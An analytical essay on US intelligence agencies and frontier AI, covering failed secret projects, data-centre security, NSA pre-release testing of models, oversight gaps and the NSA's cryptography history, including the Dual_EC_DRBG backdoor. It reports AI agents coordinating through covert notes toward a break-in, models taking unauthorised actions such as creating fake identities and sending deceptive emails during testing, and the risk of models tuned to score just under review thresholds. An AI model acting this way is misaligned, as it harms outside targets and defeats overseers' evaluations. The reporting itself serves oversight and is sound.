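Around 2000 the NSA began Trailblazer, a system for finding useful intelligence in fast-growing internet and mobile phone traffic. In 2005 its director, General Michael Hayden, told senators that the project was late and several hundred million dollars over budget. The agency gave up on it the following year. Press reports put the total cost at about $1.2 billion.

A small team of NSA staff had built a cheaper system called ThinThread, but the agency passed it over. In 2004 the Defense Department's inspector general warned that the NSA might be developing a less capable system that would take longer and cost significantly more. Hayden later told senators that companies had done very well when the agency asked for something close to what they already made, but were no better than the NSA at inventing something new.

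The FBI began its Virtual Case File in 2001 to replace paper records of investigations. It abandoned the system in 2005 after spending about $170 million. The Justice Department's inspector general blamed vague and changing requirements, weak contracts, an unrealistic schedule and constant turnover. Five people had served as the bureau's permanent or acting chief information officer since the work began. The FBI got a working system, Sentinel, in 2012, after taking the job back from a contractor and having a smaller team build and test it in short stages.

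The newest of the three is a computer system for background checks, the National Background Investigation Services. The Defense Department started it in 2016, after hackers stole files from the Office of Personnel Management, and planned to finish it in 2019. By 2023 the department had spent more than half a billion dollars, and GAO found that the project had no reliable schedule or cost estimate. In 2024 officials drew up a new plan that ran until about 2027. In the meantime, investigators needed old systems inherited from the Office of Personnel Management.

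Secrecy cannot explain all these failures. The FBI's system and the background-check system were public programmes with public auditors, and they failed in much the same way as Trailblazer.

### What the successes had in common

| Project | Who designed it | What success meant | Mainly software? |
|---|---|---|---|
| U-2 | Lockheed, before the government asked | Clear pictures from 70,000 feet | No |
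| CORONA | A small team with a few contractors | Usable film came back | No |
| Soviet bomb | The Americans | It exploded | No |
| Future Imagery Architecture | Boeing, new to such satellites | Better pictures, plus many users' other demands | No |
| Trailblazer | Contractors, attempting something new | Never clear | Yes |
| Virtual Case File | A contractor, to changing FBI requests | Kept changing | Yes |
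| Background checks | Officials and contractors, to changing plans | Old systems switched off | Yes |

The successful projects all had a simple test that nobody could dispute, and two of them started from a design someone had already worked out. Most of the failures were software projects. An agency can keep changing its software requirements for years, whereas the missing parts of an unfinished plane are obvious. But hardware projects can also fail, as the Future Imagery Architecture did, and the FBI's second attempt at a software case system worked.

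The projects are harder to compare by size. The U-2's small headquarters could settle questions quickly, but Beria's project also succeeded, and it had hundreds of thousands of workers. Having a small group of decision-makers probably matters more than having a small workforce. General Leslie Groves ran the huge Manhattan Project from a modest office in Washington.

Seven projects cannot prove any of this. Suppose that some feature has no effect on success, and that each project has it or lacks it on the toss of a coin. The feature would still separate three successes from four failures perfectly with a probability of

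2 × (1/2)^7 = 1/64

Someone who tried ten unrelated features would have about a 15% chance of finding at least one that perfectly separated the successes from the failures. Project dates also separate them perfectly, since all three successes came before the end of 1960 and all four failures began after 1998. Cold War urgency or simpler purchasing rules might therefore explain the difference.

The choice of cases also skews the evidence, because agency historians like to write about successes and auditors look for problems. People who hold up the U-2 as a model rarely mention the A-12, a faster spy plane that Johnson's team also built for the CIA. It first flew about a year late and cost well over its original price, although the customer and the methods were much the same.

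Many failed secret projects are probably still secret. The public knows about Trailblazer largely because frustrated NSA employees complained to auditors and a newspaper investigated. The government later prosecuted one of the employees, Thomas Drake, though it dropped the serious charges in 2011. If Eisenhower had cancelled CORONA after its twelfth failure, the public might know it only by its cover story, as a series of scientific satellites that failed. The failure rate of secret projects could be much higher than the known cases suggest, and nobody outside government can calculate it.

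### The embassy in Moscow

An SL5 data centre has to be secure as a building. The US failed badly at this with its new embassy in Moscow, which Soviet workers began building in 1979. American officials let them cast concrete panels and columns at Soviet factories without American supervision, expecting to find and remove any listening devices afterwards.

The Americans found far more bugging equipment than they had expected. The KGB had built it into the structure and scattered scrap metal through the concrete, so that scanners could not easily distinguish bugs from rubbish. In 1985 the Americans sent the Soviet workers away and stopped construction. They then spent years arguing about whether to demolish the building. In 1991 Vadim Bakatin, a reformer who had just taken over the KGB, gave the American ambassador plans of the devices, but the Americans could not be sure the plans were complete.

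In the end, American workers with security clearances removed the top two floors and built four new ones, using materials shipped under guard from the United States. The rebuilding cost about $240 million. The embassy opened in 2000, 21 years after construction began.

In 1984, after a tip from an ally, the NSA shipped the office machines from the old US embassy in Moscow home and X-rayed them. It eventually found that 16 electric typewriters from the embassy and the consulate in Leningrad contained bugs that recorded what people typed. Some of the bugs had been there for eight years, and earlier inspections had missed them.

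The typewriters are a closer parallel to a data centre than the concrete is. Microphones in the walls would threaten the rooms where researchers discuss their methods more than the rooms that hold the servers, because nobody reads model weights aloud. No American lab would hire a hostile state's builders, either. But a data centre holds huge amounts of equipment from many countries, including power supplies and cooling controls, and any networked component could contain something its buyer doesn't know about.

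The repair in Moscow suggests a way to keep costs down. The Americans built a secure section that they controlled from start to finish, rather than trying to clear the whole building of bugs, and did ordinary work elsewhere. A lab could do the same by having trusted inspectors watch the construction of the few rooms that will hold its model weights and follow every shipment into them, but it would have to decide this before construction starts.

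### What the agencies can build for AI

The agencies could not build a leading AI model themselves. In *What Trump’s National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved* (with Horowitz), Vinh Nguyen, who was the NSA's first chief responsible AI officer, writes that the United States depends on a technology it "did not design, cannot replicate, and cannot easily walk away from".

No intelligence agency today could outspend the technology companies on computing. Congress gave the main US intelligence programme $76.5 billion in fiscal year 2024 to pay for everything from spies to satellites, while Amazon alone planned to invest more than $100 billion in 2025, mostly in AI. In the 1950s, by contrast, the CIA could afford the world's best spy plane at less than $1 million apiece.

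The White House told agencies in NSPM-11, its June 2026 memorandum, to adapt commercial or openly available models. They may customise models or develop their own where a commercial product is unsuitable for security or mission reasons. Customising is the realistic option for the most capable systems. An agency could still train a small model for a narrow job, such as translating recordings in a rare dialect, without giving a company access to them.

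Nguyen proposes that agencies reduce this dependence by buying from several rivals and building their own means of testing what they buy. This seems sensible, but switching suppliers is harder than signing contracts with several of them, because analysts build their work around how one model behaves and a replacement needs new testing.

The CIA has shown that it can buy new technology from a commercial supplier. In 2013 it hired Amazon to build a private version of its commercial cloud for the intelligence agencies, in a deal worth up to $600 million over ten years. IBM had offered a lower price, but the CIA thought Amazon's system was better. IBM protested, and the CIA could go ahead only after a court ruled for Amazon that October. The cloud opened in 2014, cut off from the public internet. In 2020 the CIA gave cloud contracts to five competing companies.

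The CIA paid extra for a product that already worked and had Amazon install it on a guarded site, whereas the NRO had paid less for the Future Imagery Architecture, which had yet to be built. The CIA's approach also fits the lesson Hayden drew from Trailblazer.

However, the cloud is only a partial precedent for protecting AI labs. It shows that a company can run its technology inside a secret network for a government customer, but not that an agency can protect the company's own training work, where hundreds of researchers need to change the system every day.

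Section 4(b) of NSPM-11, which covers larger sites, gave officials 90 days, until 3 September 2026, to plan how national security agencies will get enough computing power. The plan should include high-security AI computing facilities and a range for testing AI, but both depend on money from Congress. The order was meant for agencies' own use of AI, so a lab can't assume it would get space in these facilities.

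The NSA's experience with its data centre in Utah is discouraging. The building cost well over a billion dollars, and in 2013 *The Wall Street Journal* reported that repeated electrical failures had destroyed equipment and delayed its opening by a year. It was designed to draw 65 megawatts, while the largest AI sites now need a gigawatt or more, at least 15 times as much. The Energy Department has more relevant experience, because its nuclear weapons laboratories have run some of the world's fastest computers for secret work, but even its biggest machines use far less power than a leading AI lab's training site.

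No one could build such a site in secret either. An order for one altimeter attracted attention in 1955, so an order for a gigawatt of electricity will certainly do so now. Satellites can photograph the cooling equipment, and local residents will probably object at a public meeting. The agencies would have to protect a site that every foreign intelligence service can locate.

It would be best to leave construction to companies that already build large data centres. The agencies could share what they know about bugs, tampered equipment and state hackers, and check the secure rooms as they are built. They could also give the project the kind of simple test that Trailblazer lacked. Before a lab moves in its best model, it could put a worthless file of the same size in the enclave and invite a state-level red team to steal it. If the team gets the file out, the building isn't ready. A failed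 attempt would be some evidence that the defences work, but the lab should repeat the test whenever the equipment or staff change.

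## Testing models before release, and who checks the testers

Red teams that attack data centres test whether labs can keep their models from thieves, but somebody also has to test what paying customers could do with those models. President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, gave the NSA the leading role in testing new models for hacking ability. Companies take part voluntarily, but a news report in December claimed that the administration had been secretly rejecting models.

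### Section 3, step by step

Section 3 of the order gave the Treasury Secretary and the directors of the NSA and CISA 60 days, until 1 August, to set up the programme. They first had to develop a classified set of tests for "advanced cyber capabilities". Trump didn't define the phrase, but it presumably covers finding flaws in software and using them to break into networks. The officials also had to set the threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".

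The NSA's director makes "such a determination" after consulting the national cyber director, the president's science adviser, CISA and others. The wording is unclear about whether the director sets the threshold, decides which models cross it, or both. DiMolfetta takes it to mean deciding which models cross it. On any of these readings, the head of a spy agency decides, with advice from civilians. Ropes & Gray, a law firm, pointed out that a company may not know in advance whether its model will cross the threshold. Outsiders also could not comment on the criteria, although they usually can when the federal government sets a standard.

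The officials then had to design a voluntary framework. A developer can ask the government whether a model counts as covered. If it does, the developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to "other trusted partners". These partners are the first outside users and may get the model well before the public does, so the order doesn't tie the 30 days to public release, as some press accounts do. The government has to accept conditions on confidentiality, security and how it uses the model.

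The developer and the government choose the trusted partners together. Early access is meant to let defenders find and fix flaws before attackers get an equally good model. Trump also told officials in the order to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get access to covered models where appropriate. Early access is also a commercial advantage, and Ropes & Gray warned that the choice of partners could create a privileged tier of companies.

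Section 3(c) provides only that nothing in section 3 authorises a licensing requirement, so it is narrower than the ban on compulsory licensing it is often said to be. The government keeps whatever powers it has under other laws, and it used one of them the same month. *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026) reports that the government put export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5, which effectively took them off the market until the company had strengthened their security. Export controls let the government restrict the supply of a technology to foreigners, and a company that sells over the internet can't easily serve only Americans.

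### What has run since August

The officials finished the framework by their deadline, but the White House didn't publish it. The tests and thresholds are classified, while the framework itself is unclassified but withheld, according to Constantin's *The White House says its AI framework is done* (2026). CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reported that the framework was still unpublished on 10 September. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had commented on a draft, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026).

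People briefed at the White House on 4 August described the framework to reporters. In their account, published in Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), it covers models that are closed-source, have state-of-the-art capabilities and pose a national security risk, but it does not clearly define the last two criteria. Officials from several agencies review the models, which stay in high-security environments with detailed logs of who uses them. The officials want to review models that are as close to release as possible.

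Testing a nearly finished model makes sense, because results from an early version may not apply to the one customers get. But by then the lab's own staff may have been using it for months. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*, suggests that the framework would limit employees' access during the 30 days, but that leaves the earlier months uncovered. OpenAI's researchers traced the July break-in at Hugging Face back to early May, when AI agents struggling with security tasks began leaving one another notes in an internal code repository. The agents later shared partial attacks and handed over tasks. A review just before release would have started too late to prevent this.

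The framework also leaves out open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download. Officials told companies that they were considering adding them, according to *Trump Admin Considering Expanding AI Framework to Open Models* (Mitchell, 2026). The exclusion spares smaller developers a burden, though some fear that customers will prefer models the government has approved. It is hard to justify on grounds of risk, because the developer of a closed model can block a hacker's account or add safeguards after release, but nobody can recall an open model. Testing before release is therefore most useful for open models. American officials are particularly worried about open models from China, whose developers would be unlikely to submit them to the NSA even if the framework covered them.

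It is unclear how far the formal programme has got. In August the NSA's deputy director, Tim Kosiba, said "We want access to all the models", but didn't say whether any developer had handed over an unreleased one. Less formal reviews took place earlier. The government worked with OpenAI before the release of GPT-5.6 in July, and Google gave the government early access to 3.5 Flash Cyber. Hale (2026), *'We hope to sign the agreement soon'*, reported that the White House was also pressing Meta to join. Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework* reported that the framework would probably mirror these reviews. No public list shows which models the government has tested since then, or how they did.

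### What the NSA can add to a test

The answers to published hacking tests may end up in a model's training data, and the model can then score well from memory. The NSA can avoid this by using flaws that only it knows about. If a model finds one in a test system, it has almost certainly discovered the flaw for itself. The agency can also build realistic targets, because it protects military networks and spies on foreign ones. DiMolfetta cites a *New York Times* report that NSA staff were using Mythos to test the defences of US military networks and to look for weaknesses in those of China, Russia, North Korea and Iran.

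Even a very good test is better at showing that a model is dangerous than that it is safe. Suppose a model has a chance p of breaking into a network on each attempt, and the attempts are independent. The chance that it fails n times in a row is

(1 − p)^n

If a model's true success rate is 3% and the NSA tries 100 times, it has about a 5% chance of seeing no successes. So 100 failures can't comfortably rule out a 3% success rate. At that rate, a criminal who ran the same model 1,000 times would succeed about 30 times. Attackers also have longer than 30 days and may build better tools around the model than the testers did. The agency would be wise to set its threshold well below the level of ability it fears.

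### What the order leaves out

Trump's order covers only hacking ability, so officials don't have to test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon or whether it obeys its developers. Tests of hacking ability and obedience can give opposite results. A model that hacks superbly but stays within its instructions would exceed the NSA's threshold, while one that hacks less well but attacks strangers without permission might not.

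Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, ran into the second problem in July. During its hacking tests, Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations, 17 of them by Mythos 5. According to Nolan, the models created fake identities on GitHub, a site where programmers share code, and sent deceptive emails. The institute had deliberately given the models internet access and switched off key safety filters. It traced the 19 actions to a few connected behaviours, but its researchers still didn't fully understand why the models had acted against real targets.

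Testing how well a model can hack gives some protection against disobedient models, since they can do more damage if they hack well. The NSA's staff are experts in breaking into computers, but they have no obvious advantage over researchers elsewhere in working out why a model ignores its instructions.

### The civilian testers

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the Commerce Department's testing body, covers more kinds of risk and used to work more openly. In May 2026 the department signed new testing agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). CAISI had also published evaluations of Chinese models and reported security flaws in DeepSeek's.

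In June, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that the White House was restricting CAISI. Senator Ted Budd, a Republican, wrote to two White House officials about reports that CAISI had been ordered to stop publishing its findings. In the letter, released by Senator Budd's office (2026), he praised the NSA's expertise but argued that publishing results helps other researchers and lets businesses avoid unsafe Chinese models. He asked for CAISI and the NSA to work together. Under the June order, the Commerce Department is consulted through CAISI's parent agency but makes no decisions.

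The British institute is part of the technology ministry, but it has had ties to GCHQ, the signals intelligence agency, from the start. GCHQ's director sat on the advisory board of the taskforce that became the institute in 2023. When ministers renamed it in 2025 to stress security, they said it would draw on GCHQ's National Cyber Security Centre.

| | NSA | CAISI | AI Security Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
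| Parent | Department of War | Department of Commerce | British technology ministry |
| Tests | Hacking ability | Hacking and other security risks | Hacking, biological and chemical risks, and loss of control |
| Publishes results | Tests are classified | Yes, until reported orders to stop in June 2026 | Often |
| Can block a release | Not under the June order | No | No |

The British arrangement seems better suited to most of this work. Civil servants can use a spy agency's knowledge without letting it decide what the public learns, and the institute admitted its own 19 mishaps, which the NSA seems unlikely to do. But the institute depends on companies' cooperation, and most of the leading ones are American, so it would struggle if the US government told them to stop sharing unreleased models.

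Lori Trahan, a Democratic congresswoman, wants oversight to be in a civilian agency, "where it can be seen and questioned". She is a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan bill that would put it there. The agency would still need the NSA for tests that involve secret flaws or classified networks.

### Reports of rejected models

On 6 December, VandeHei (2026) wrote in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* that the NSA "occasionally slows" unreleased models and examines them more thoroughly than the public knows. He added that "the administration has rejected or pulled back several models", and compared the arrangement, which he mostly approved of, to "a secret regulatory regime".

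VandeHei named no models, dates or sources for this claim. He also attributed the rejections to the administration, so it isn't clear whether the NSA made them or gave its findings to officials who did. "Pulled back" could refer partly to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, whose suspension in June was public, in which case there may have been few secret rejections. Some of the companies may have agreed to wait, or wanted to. No public document identifies a legal power that officials used against any model besides those two.

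Two days later the NSA denied that it was slowing AI. According to *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* (Barrett, 2026), the agency was responding to reports that it had asked labs to pause research on breaking encryption. The denial conflicts with VandeHei's description of the agency, but it could be true even if other officials had rejected models.

Companies could also feel unable to refuse a request that is legally voluntary. In its analysis of the order, Ropes & Gray predicted that voluntary rules could become expected in practice, because companies that stay out may face informal pressure. The export controls in June will have increased that pressure, because a lab told that officials would "prefer" a later release now knows that they have already found a way to stop one.

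Some of these rejections may have been right. Employees at Anthropic and OpenAI reportedly think some of their unreleased models are too dangerous to release, so it would be odd if government testers never objected. But if the tests, thresholds, rules and decisions are all secret, outsiders can't tell a sound objection from a mistaken or political one. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, argued that "we can't have secret, voluntary rules" for such an important technology.

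### Clayton's task force

Director of National Intelligence Jay Clayton leads the Super Intelligence Force, which is supposed to coordinate all this. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) lists Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent as members. *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (Associated Press, 2026) also lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices. The group reports to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Trump said it would consult consumers, public interest groups, religious organisations and AI companies.

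A few days before Trump announced the task force, he and six AI companies signed a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. The task force must carry out the accord. In October it told labs to report incidents and warned that "a failure to take responsibility will not be tolerated", Stan reported. Gold (2026), in *The national intelligence chief steering AI*, describes the group as trying to make companies behave responsibly under existing law, and found that Clayton had received mostly good reviews in Washington.

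*CFR outlines priorities for White House AI task force* (Daws, 2026) reports that Clayton may let the industry set up its own body to write safety and security standards. He knows this model from chairing the Securities and Exchange Commission, which supervises a self-regulatory body for American stockbrokers. That body can fine brokers and expel them from the business, and the commission approves its rules in public under powers granted by Congress. Without similar legislation, an AI body would depend on companies' willingness to remain members.

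Choosing Clayton also puts an intelligence official in charge of policy for a commercial industry. VandeHei thinks the NSA's hidden work on AI safety almost certainly influenced the choice. Clayton can see the agency's secret findings, which should help him judge what companies tell him. But he would be an awkward person to investigate complaints about the NSA's testing.

### Tester, customer and opponent

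The NSA also wants to use the models it tests, which gives it a reason to pass them or to get hold of them early. Because it hacks foreign networks, it may want to keep the most useful flaws a model finds secret, as it did for years with the flaw behind EternalBlue. Its parent department may also be in a dispute with the company whose model the NSA is judging.

All three pressures apply to Anthropic. The company refused to let the military use its models for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that choose and attack targets without human control. In February 2026 the Pentagon moved to stop doing business with Anthropic and to make its own suppliers do the same. It declared the company a "supply-chain risk", a label meant for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage American systems. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge temporarily blocked parts of the government's action. The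 dispute was still unresolved in August.

Meanwhile the NSA, part of the same department, was using Anthropic's strongest model. Axios' *NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026) reported in April that the military was broadening its use of the company's tools while arguing in court that they threatened national security. In June, parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5 because of the export-control fight between the company and the administration, according to DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access amid Anthropic supply chain dispute* (2026). The administration later lifted the restrictions.

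None of this proves that anyone distorted a test result. The NSA's use of Mythos suggests that its technical staff can form their own view of a company regardless of what their superiors argue in court. But the June order doesn't require the people who test a model to be separate from those who want to use it, or from those negotiating the military's contracts. A lab that thinks it has been treated unfairly has no outside body to appeal to, and under the order's final section it gains no right to sue.

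Trump has also removed some of the rules on agencies' own use of AI. His June memorandum on AI in national security replaced one from the Biden administration. According to EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026), the earlier policy prohibited certain uses and required extra checks on others, while the new one tells agencies to respect Americans' rights without explaining how. EPIC campaigns for privacy, so its criticism is unsurprising, but it is relevant here because the dispute with Anthropic was partly about surveillance.

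### The telephone records

The NSA has before run a programme under a public law that the government interpreted in secret. From 2001 the agency collected records of most Americans' phone calls, showing which numbers had called each other, when and for how long. From 2006 it did so under section 215 of the Patriot Act, which let the FBI obtain business records "relevant" to an authorised investigation. The government argued that the whole collection was relevant because some of the records would turn out to involve terrorists. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court, which sits in secret, accepted this interpretation, which hardly anyone could have guessed from reading the law.

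After Edward Snowden exposed the programme in 2013, the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board, an independent federal agency, examined it. In January 2014 the board found by three votes to two that section 215 didn't provide an adequate legal basis for it. The majority pointed out that the records had no link to a particular investigation when the NSA collected them, and that the law allowed the FBI, not the NSA, to receive records. They also found no case in which the programme had made a concrete difference to a counterterrorism investigation of a threat to the United States. The two dissenters thought the government's reading of the law was reasonable. Congress ended the bulk collection in 2015.

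More than a dozen judges approved the NSA programme, but they heard only the government's side, and none wrote a full opinion explaining its legal basis until August 2013. In 2009 the Justice Department told the court that the NSA had broken the rules for years. The agency had been checking new records every day against a list of nearly 18,000 phone numbers, of which only about 1,900 met the required standard of suspicion. The judge was furious and tightened the rules, but he had relied on the government to report its own violations.

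Members of the congressional intelligence committees knew about the programme too. Senator Ron Wyden thought the secret interpretation was wrong and warned in 2011 that Americans would be stunned to learn of it, but he couldn't legally tell them what it was.

A serious abuse is harder to hide in model testing than in the NSA's collection of phone records, because an AI company knows when officials have asked it to hold back a model, and it has lawyers. Phone customers didn't know that the NSA had their records. But companies that want government contracts have a reason to keep quiet, and customers can't complain about the loss of a model if they don't know it exists.

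### How much needs to be secret

There is a good case for keeping the tests themselves secret. Publishing a test built on an unknown flaw would reveal that flaw to hackers. A lab could also train its model to do well on published tests, or to score just below the threshold to avoid review. Some overseers can still see classified material. Congressional committees can demand the results, inspectors general can audit the testing, and judges can read secret evidence in private.

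Inspectors general may be the best of these. In 2016 the Defense Department's inspector general showed that the NSA had exaggerated how much it had fixed after the Snowden leaks, which no outsider could have established. But the president can dismiss inspectors general, and in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 of them, including the Defense Department's. Courts will probably hear few cases, because a company has to sue first. The privacy board may be unable to help at all, because its legal mandate covers action against terrorism and it would have trouble claiming authority over tests of commercial software.

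The case for secrecy is much weaker for the framework, which isn't classified. The government could publish the framework's definitions, its rules for choosing trusted partners and its procedure for objecting to a model, and a hacker would learn almost nothing. The government could also report how many models it reviewed each year, how many it delayed or rejected, and under what legal power. Since 2014, the office that Clayton now runs has published similar yearly figures on how often the agencies use their main surveillance powers, without naming the targets.

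## When an agency asks researchers to hold back: cryptography

In the autumn of 2026, the NSA reportedly asked AI labs to stop a whole line of research on cryptography, the mathematics that keeps messages, payments and passwords secret. The agency had tried to restrain cryptography researchers once before, in the late 1970s, and mostly failed.

### One agency with two jobs

The NSA protects the American government's codes and breaks those of other governments. The two jobs rarely clashed while each country built its own secret cipher machines. Today banks, hospitals, foreign ministries and American weapons makers mostly rely on the same few published encryption methods. If the NSA finds a weakness in one of them, it can keep the weakness secret and use it to read foreign messages, or disclose it to protect everyone, including the people it spies on.

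NSA staff call the ideal weakness "nobody but us", meaning that only the agency has the skill, computing power or secret key to exploit it. In theory such a weakness leaves Americans no less secure, but only if the agency is right that no rival will catch up.

In December 2013, a panel that President Obama had appointed after the Snowden leaks recommended moving most of the NSA's defensive work to a separate agency. Instead, the NSA merged its offensive and defensive branches in 2016, then set up a cybersecurity directorate in 2019. A reasonable argument for keeping both jobs together is that people who break codes know best which ones are safe. But combining them leaves outsiders unsure whether a given piece of NSA advice serves offense or defense.

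### The dispute of 1977 to 1982

Until the 1970s, few people outside governments studied codes. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman of Stanford University showed how two strangers could agree on a secret key over a line that anyone could tap. A year later, three researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology invented RSA, which became one of the main methods of securing the internet. It relies on the difficulty of recovering two large prime numbers from their product.

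In July 1977 Joseph Meyer wrote to the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, which was about to hold a conference with several papers on codes. He warned that presenting them might break the law on arms exports. Meyer signed as an ordinary member, but journalists found out that he worked for the NSA. Stanford's lawyer told Hellman that the university would defend him but couldn't promise to protect his students, so Hellman presented their papers himself. Nobody prosecuted him. The agency said Meyer had acted on his own, and the Senate Intelligence Committee accepted this.

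In the spring of 1978, the government then issued official secrecy orders to George Davida, a computer scientist in Wisconsin who had designed a cipher device, and to a group in Seattle that had invented a cheap voice scrambler. It acted under a 1951 law that lets it forbid inventors to disclose what they have tried to patent. Violations are punishable by up to two years in prison. The inventors went to the press, and Davida's university protested. The government lifted Davida's order within about two months and the Seattle group's that autumn.

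Admiral Bobby Inman, the NSA's director, concluded that he needed the researchers' cooperation. In a public speech in January 1979, he argued that open work on codes could expose weaknesses in American systems and teach foreign governments to protect theirs. He wanted a law restricting some publications. The American Council on Education, which represents universities, set up a study group that included Hellman, Davida and the NSA's top lawyer. In February 1981 the group recommended a voluntary scheme instead.

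Under the scheme, authors could send the NSA a paper before publication. The agency would reply quickly and explain any objection as far as secrecy allowed. An author who disagreed could go to a small committee, but could publish regardless of its advice. The president's science adviser would choose most of the committee's members. Davida dissented because he thought even voluntary limits would hold back research the country needed to protect its computers.

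Researchers submitted a few dozen papers in the early years and perhaps 200 by the later 1980s, though the counts are rough. The agency objected to only a handful, and usually asked for changes to the text. So the scheme did little harm, but it's hard to show that it protected much.

A 1989 case showed how easily an agency's request to hold back research could fail. Xerox sent the NSA a paper on new ciphers by Ralph Merkle, one of the students whose work Hellman had presented in 1977. The agency asked Xerox not to publish it, and Xerox agreed. But a copy reached John Gilmore, a programmer and privacy campaigner, who posted it online.

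Open research won partly because the government had weak legal grounds for restricting it. In 1978 the Justice Department had advised the White House that using arms-export rules to stop researchers from publishing would violate the First Amendment. Banks also needed good codes and would pay for them, and many skilled cryptographers worked abroad. In January 1987 the government put a secrecy order on an invention by Adi Shamir and two colleagues, who were Israelis working in Israel and had already presented it at conferences. It withdrew the order within days, reportedly after the NSA itself intervened.

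Inman later told Stanford's alumni magazine that, with hindsight, he would have worried less about lost intelligence and more about getting good encryption to companies quickly.

### Reasons to trust the NSA, and reasons not to

In the 1970s IBM designed the cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard, or DES, with the NSA's help. The agency asked for changes that it wouldn't explain, and many researchers suspected that they hid a backdoor. In 1990 Shamir and Eli Biham published a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis, in which a codebreaker encrypts pairs of messages with a chosen difference and studies how the results differ. DES resisted it surprisingly well. Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, then revealed that his team had found the attack by 1974 and built DES to withstand it. The NSA already knew of the attack and had asked IBM to keep it secret. According to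 the agency's internal history, its staff had helped strengthen the cipher.

According to the same history, the NSA also pushed for a weaker key. IBM wanted 64 bits, the agency wanted 48, and they settled on 56, which gives 2^56, or about 72 million billion, possible keys. Diffie and Hellman estimated in 1977 that a $20 million machine, which few besides the NSA could afford, could try them all in about a day. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a civil liberties group, built a key-searching machine for under $250,000 and found a key in 56 hours. Although the NSA had protected DES users from more sophisticated attacks, the short key left them exposed to anyone who could afford such a machine. Each extra bit doubles the work, so with equal luck a 64-bit key would have taken the foundation's machine 256 times as long, or about 20 months.

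Dual_EC_DRBG is much worse evidence for the agency. It is a method of generating the random numbers from which computers make secret keys, and the NSA promoted it until it became an American standard in 2006. It uses two fixed points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a kind of curve whose points can be multiplied by whole numbers. Call the generator's hidden state s. The generator publishes most of R = sQ as its random output, then calculates its next state from sP. Suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number e such that P = eQ. Then

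eR = e(sQ) = s(eQ) = sP

Someone who knows e can work out the generator's next state from one output and predict every number that follows. The generator omits 16 bits of each output, but that leaves only 65,536 possibilities to try. Anyone else would have to solve a problem that cryptographers consider infeasible.

Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed out this possible back door in 2007. The NSA had supplied the points and never showed how it chose them. In 2013 newspapers reported, from Snowden's documents, that the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards. Reuters reported the same year that the NSA had paid the company RSA $10 million to make the generator a default in RSA's software. RSA denied knowingly weakening its products. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which sets civilian standards, withdrew the generator. Nobody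 outside the NSA has proved that the agency knows e, but a senior NSA official conceded in 2015 that the agency should have dropped the generator once researchers had found the problem.

Someone else then exploited the design's weakness, which only the NSA had been able to use. Juniper Networks, an American company, used the generator in its firewalls with its own value of Q. In 2015 it found that intruders had replaced this single number with another, which probably let them decrypt customers' traffic.

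The Crypto AG deception lasted even longer. The Swiss company sold cipher machines to more than 120 countries. In 2020 *The Washington Post* and German and Swiss broadcasters revealed that the CIA and West German intelligence had secretly bought the company in 1970 and, with the NSA's help, rigged many of its machines. The Germans left in the early 1990s, but the CIA stayed until 2018. The United States learned a great deal about foreign governments from the operation, but it also gave foreign customers good reason to question who is behind American recommendations.

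The agency's 2026 advice to adopt new encryption is easier to believe than its advice on Dual_EC_DRBG, because NIST chose the main new methods in an open competition that began in 2016. Teams from many countries designed them, and researchers spent years trying to break one another's entries.

### Disclosing a flaw or keeping it

When an American agency discovers a previously unknown flaw in software or hardware, it is supposed to follow the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. The White House published the rules in 2017, after the Shadow Brokers released the NSA's hacking tools.

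The agency first reports the flaw to a secretariat, which the NSA runs. The secretariat tells the other members, which include the CIA, the FBI and the departments of Commerce, Treasury and State. They have five working days to say whether they have an interest in the flaw. The interested agencies then discuss how many people use the product, how much damage an attacker could do, how likely someone else is to find the flaw, and how useful it is for spying. If they can't agree, a review board votes, and an agency that loses the vote can appeal to the White House. If the decision is to disclose the flaw, the manufacturer normally hears within seven working days. If the flaw is kept secret, the board reconsiders it about once a year.

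The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed 91% of the flaws that went through its own review. The figure doesn't show how serious the other 9% were, or how long the agency used a flaw before disclosing it. In the post *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, privacy expert Soghoian (2026) says the process is tilted towards secrecy.

Whether holding back helps depends largely on how soon a rival would find the same flaw. Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart of RAND estimated in 2017 that outsiders find about 5.7% of the flaws in a secret stockpile each year. Trey Herr, Bruce Schneier and Christopher Morris, using other data, put yearly rediscovery at 15 to 20%. Over five years, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw is 25% at RAND's rate and 56 to 67% at the higher rates. Both studies predate AI that can find flaws in bulk, so the rates are probably higher now.

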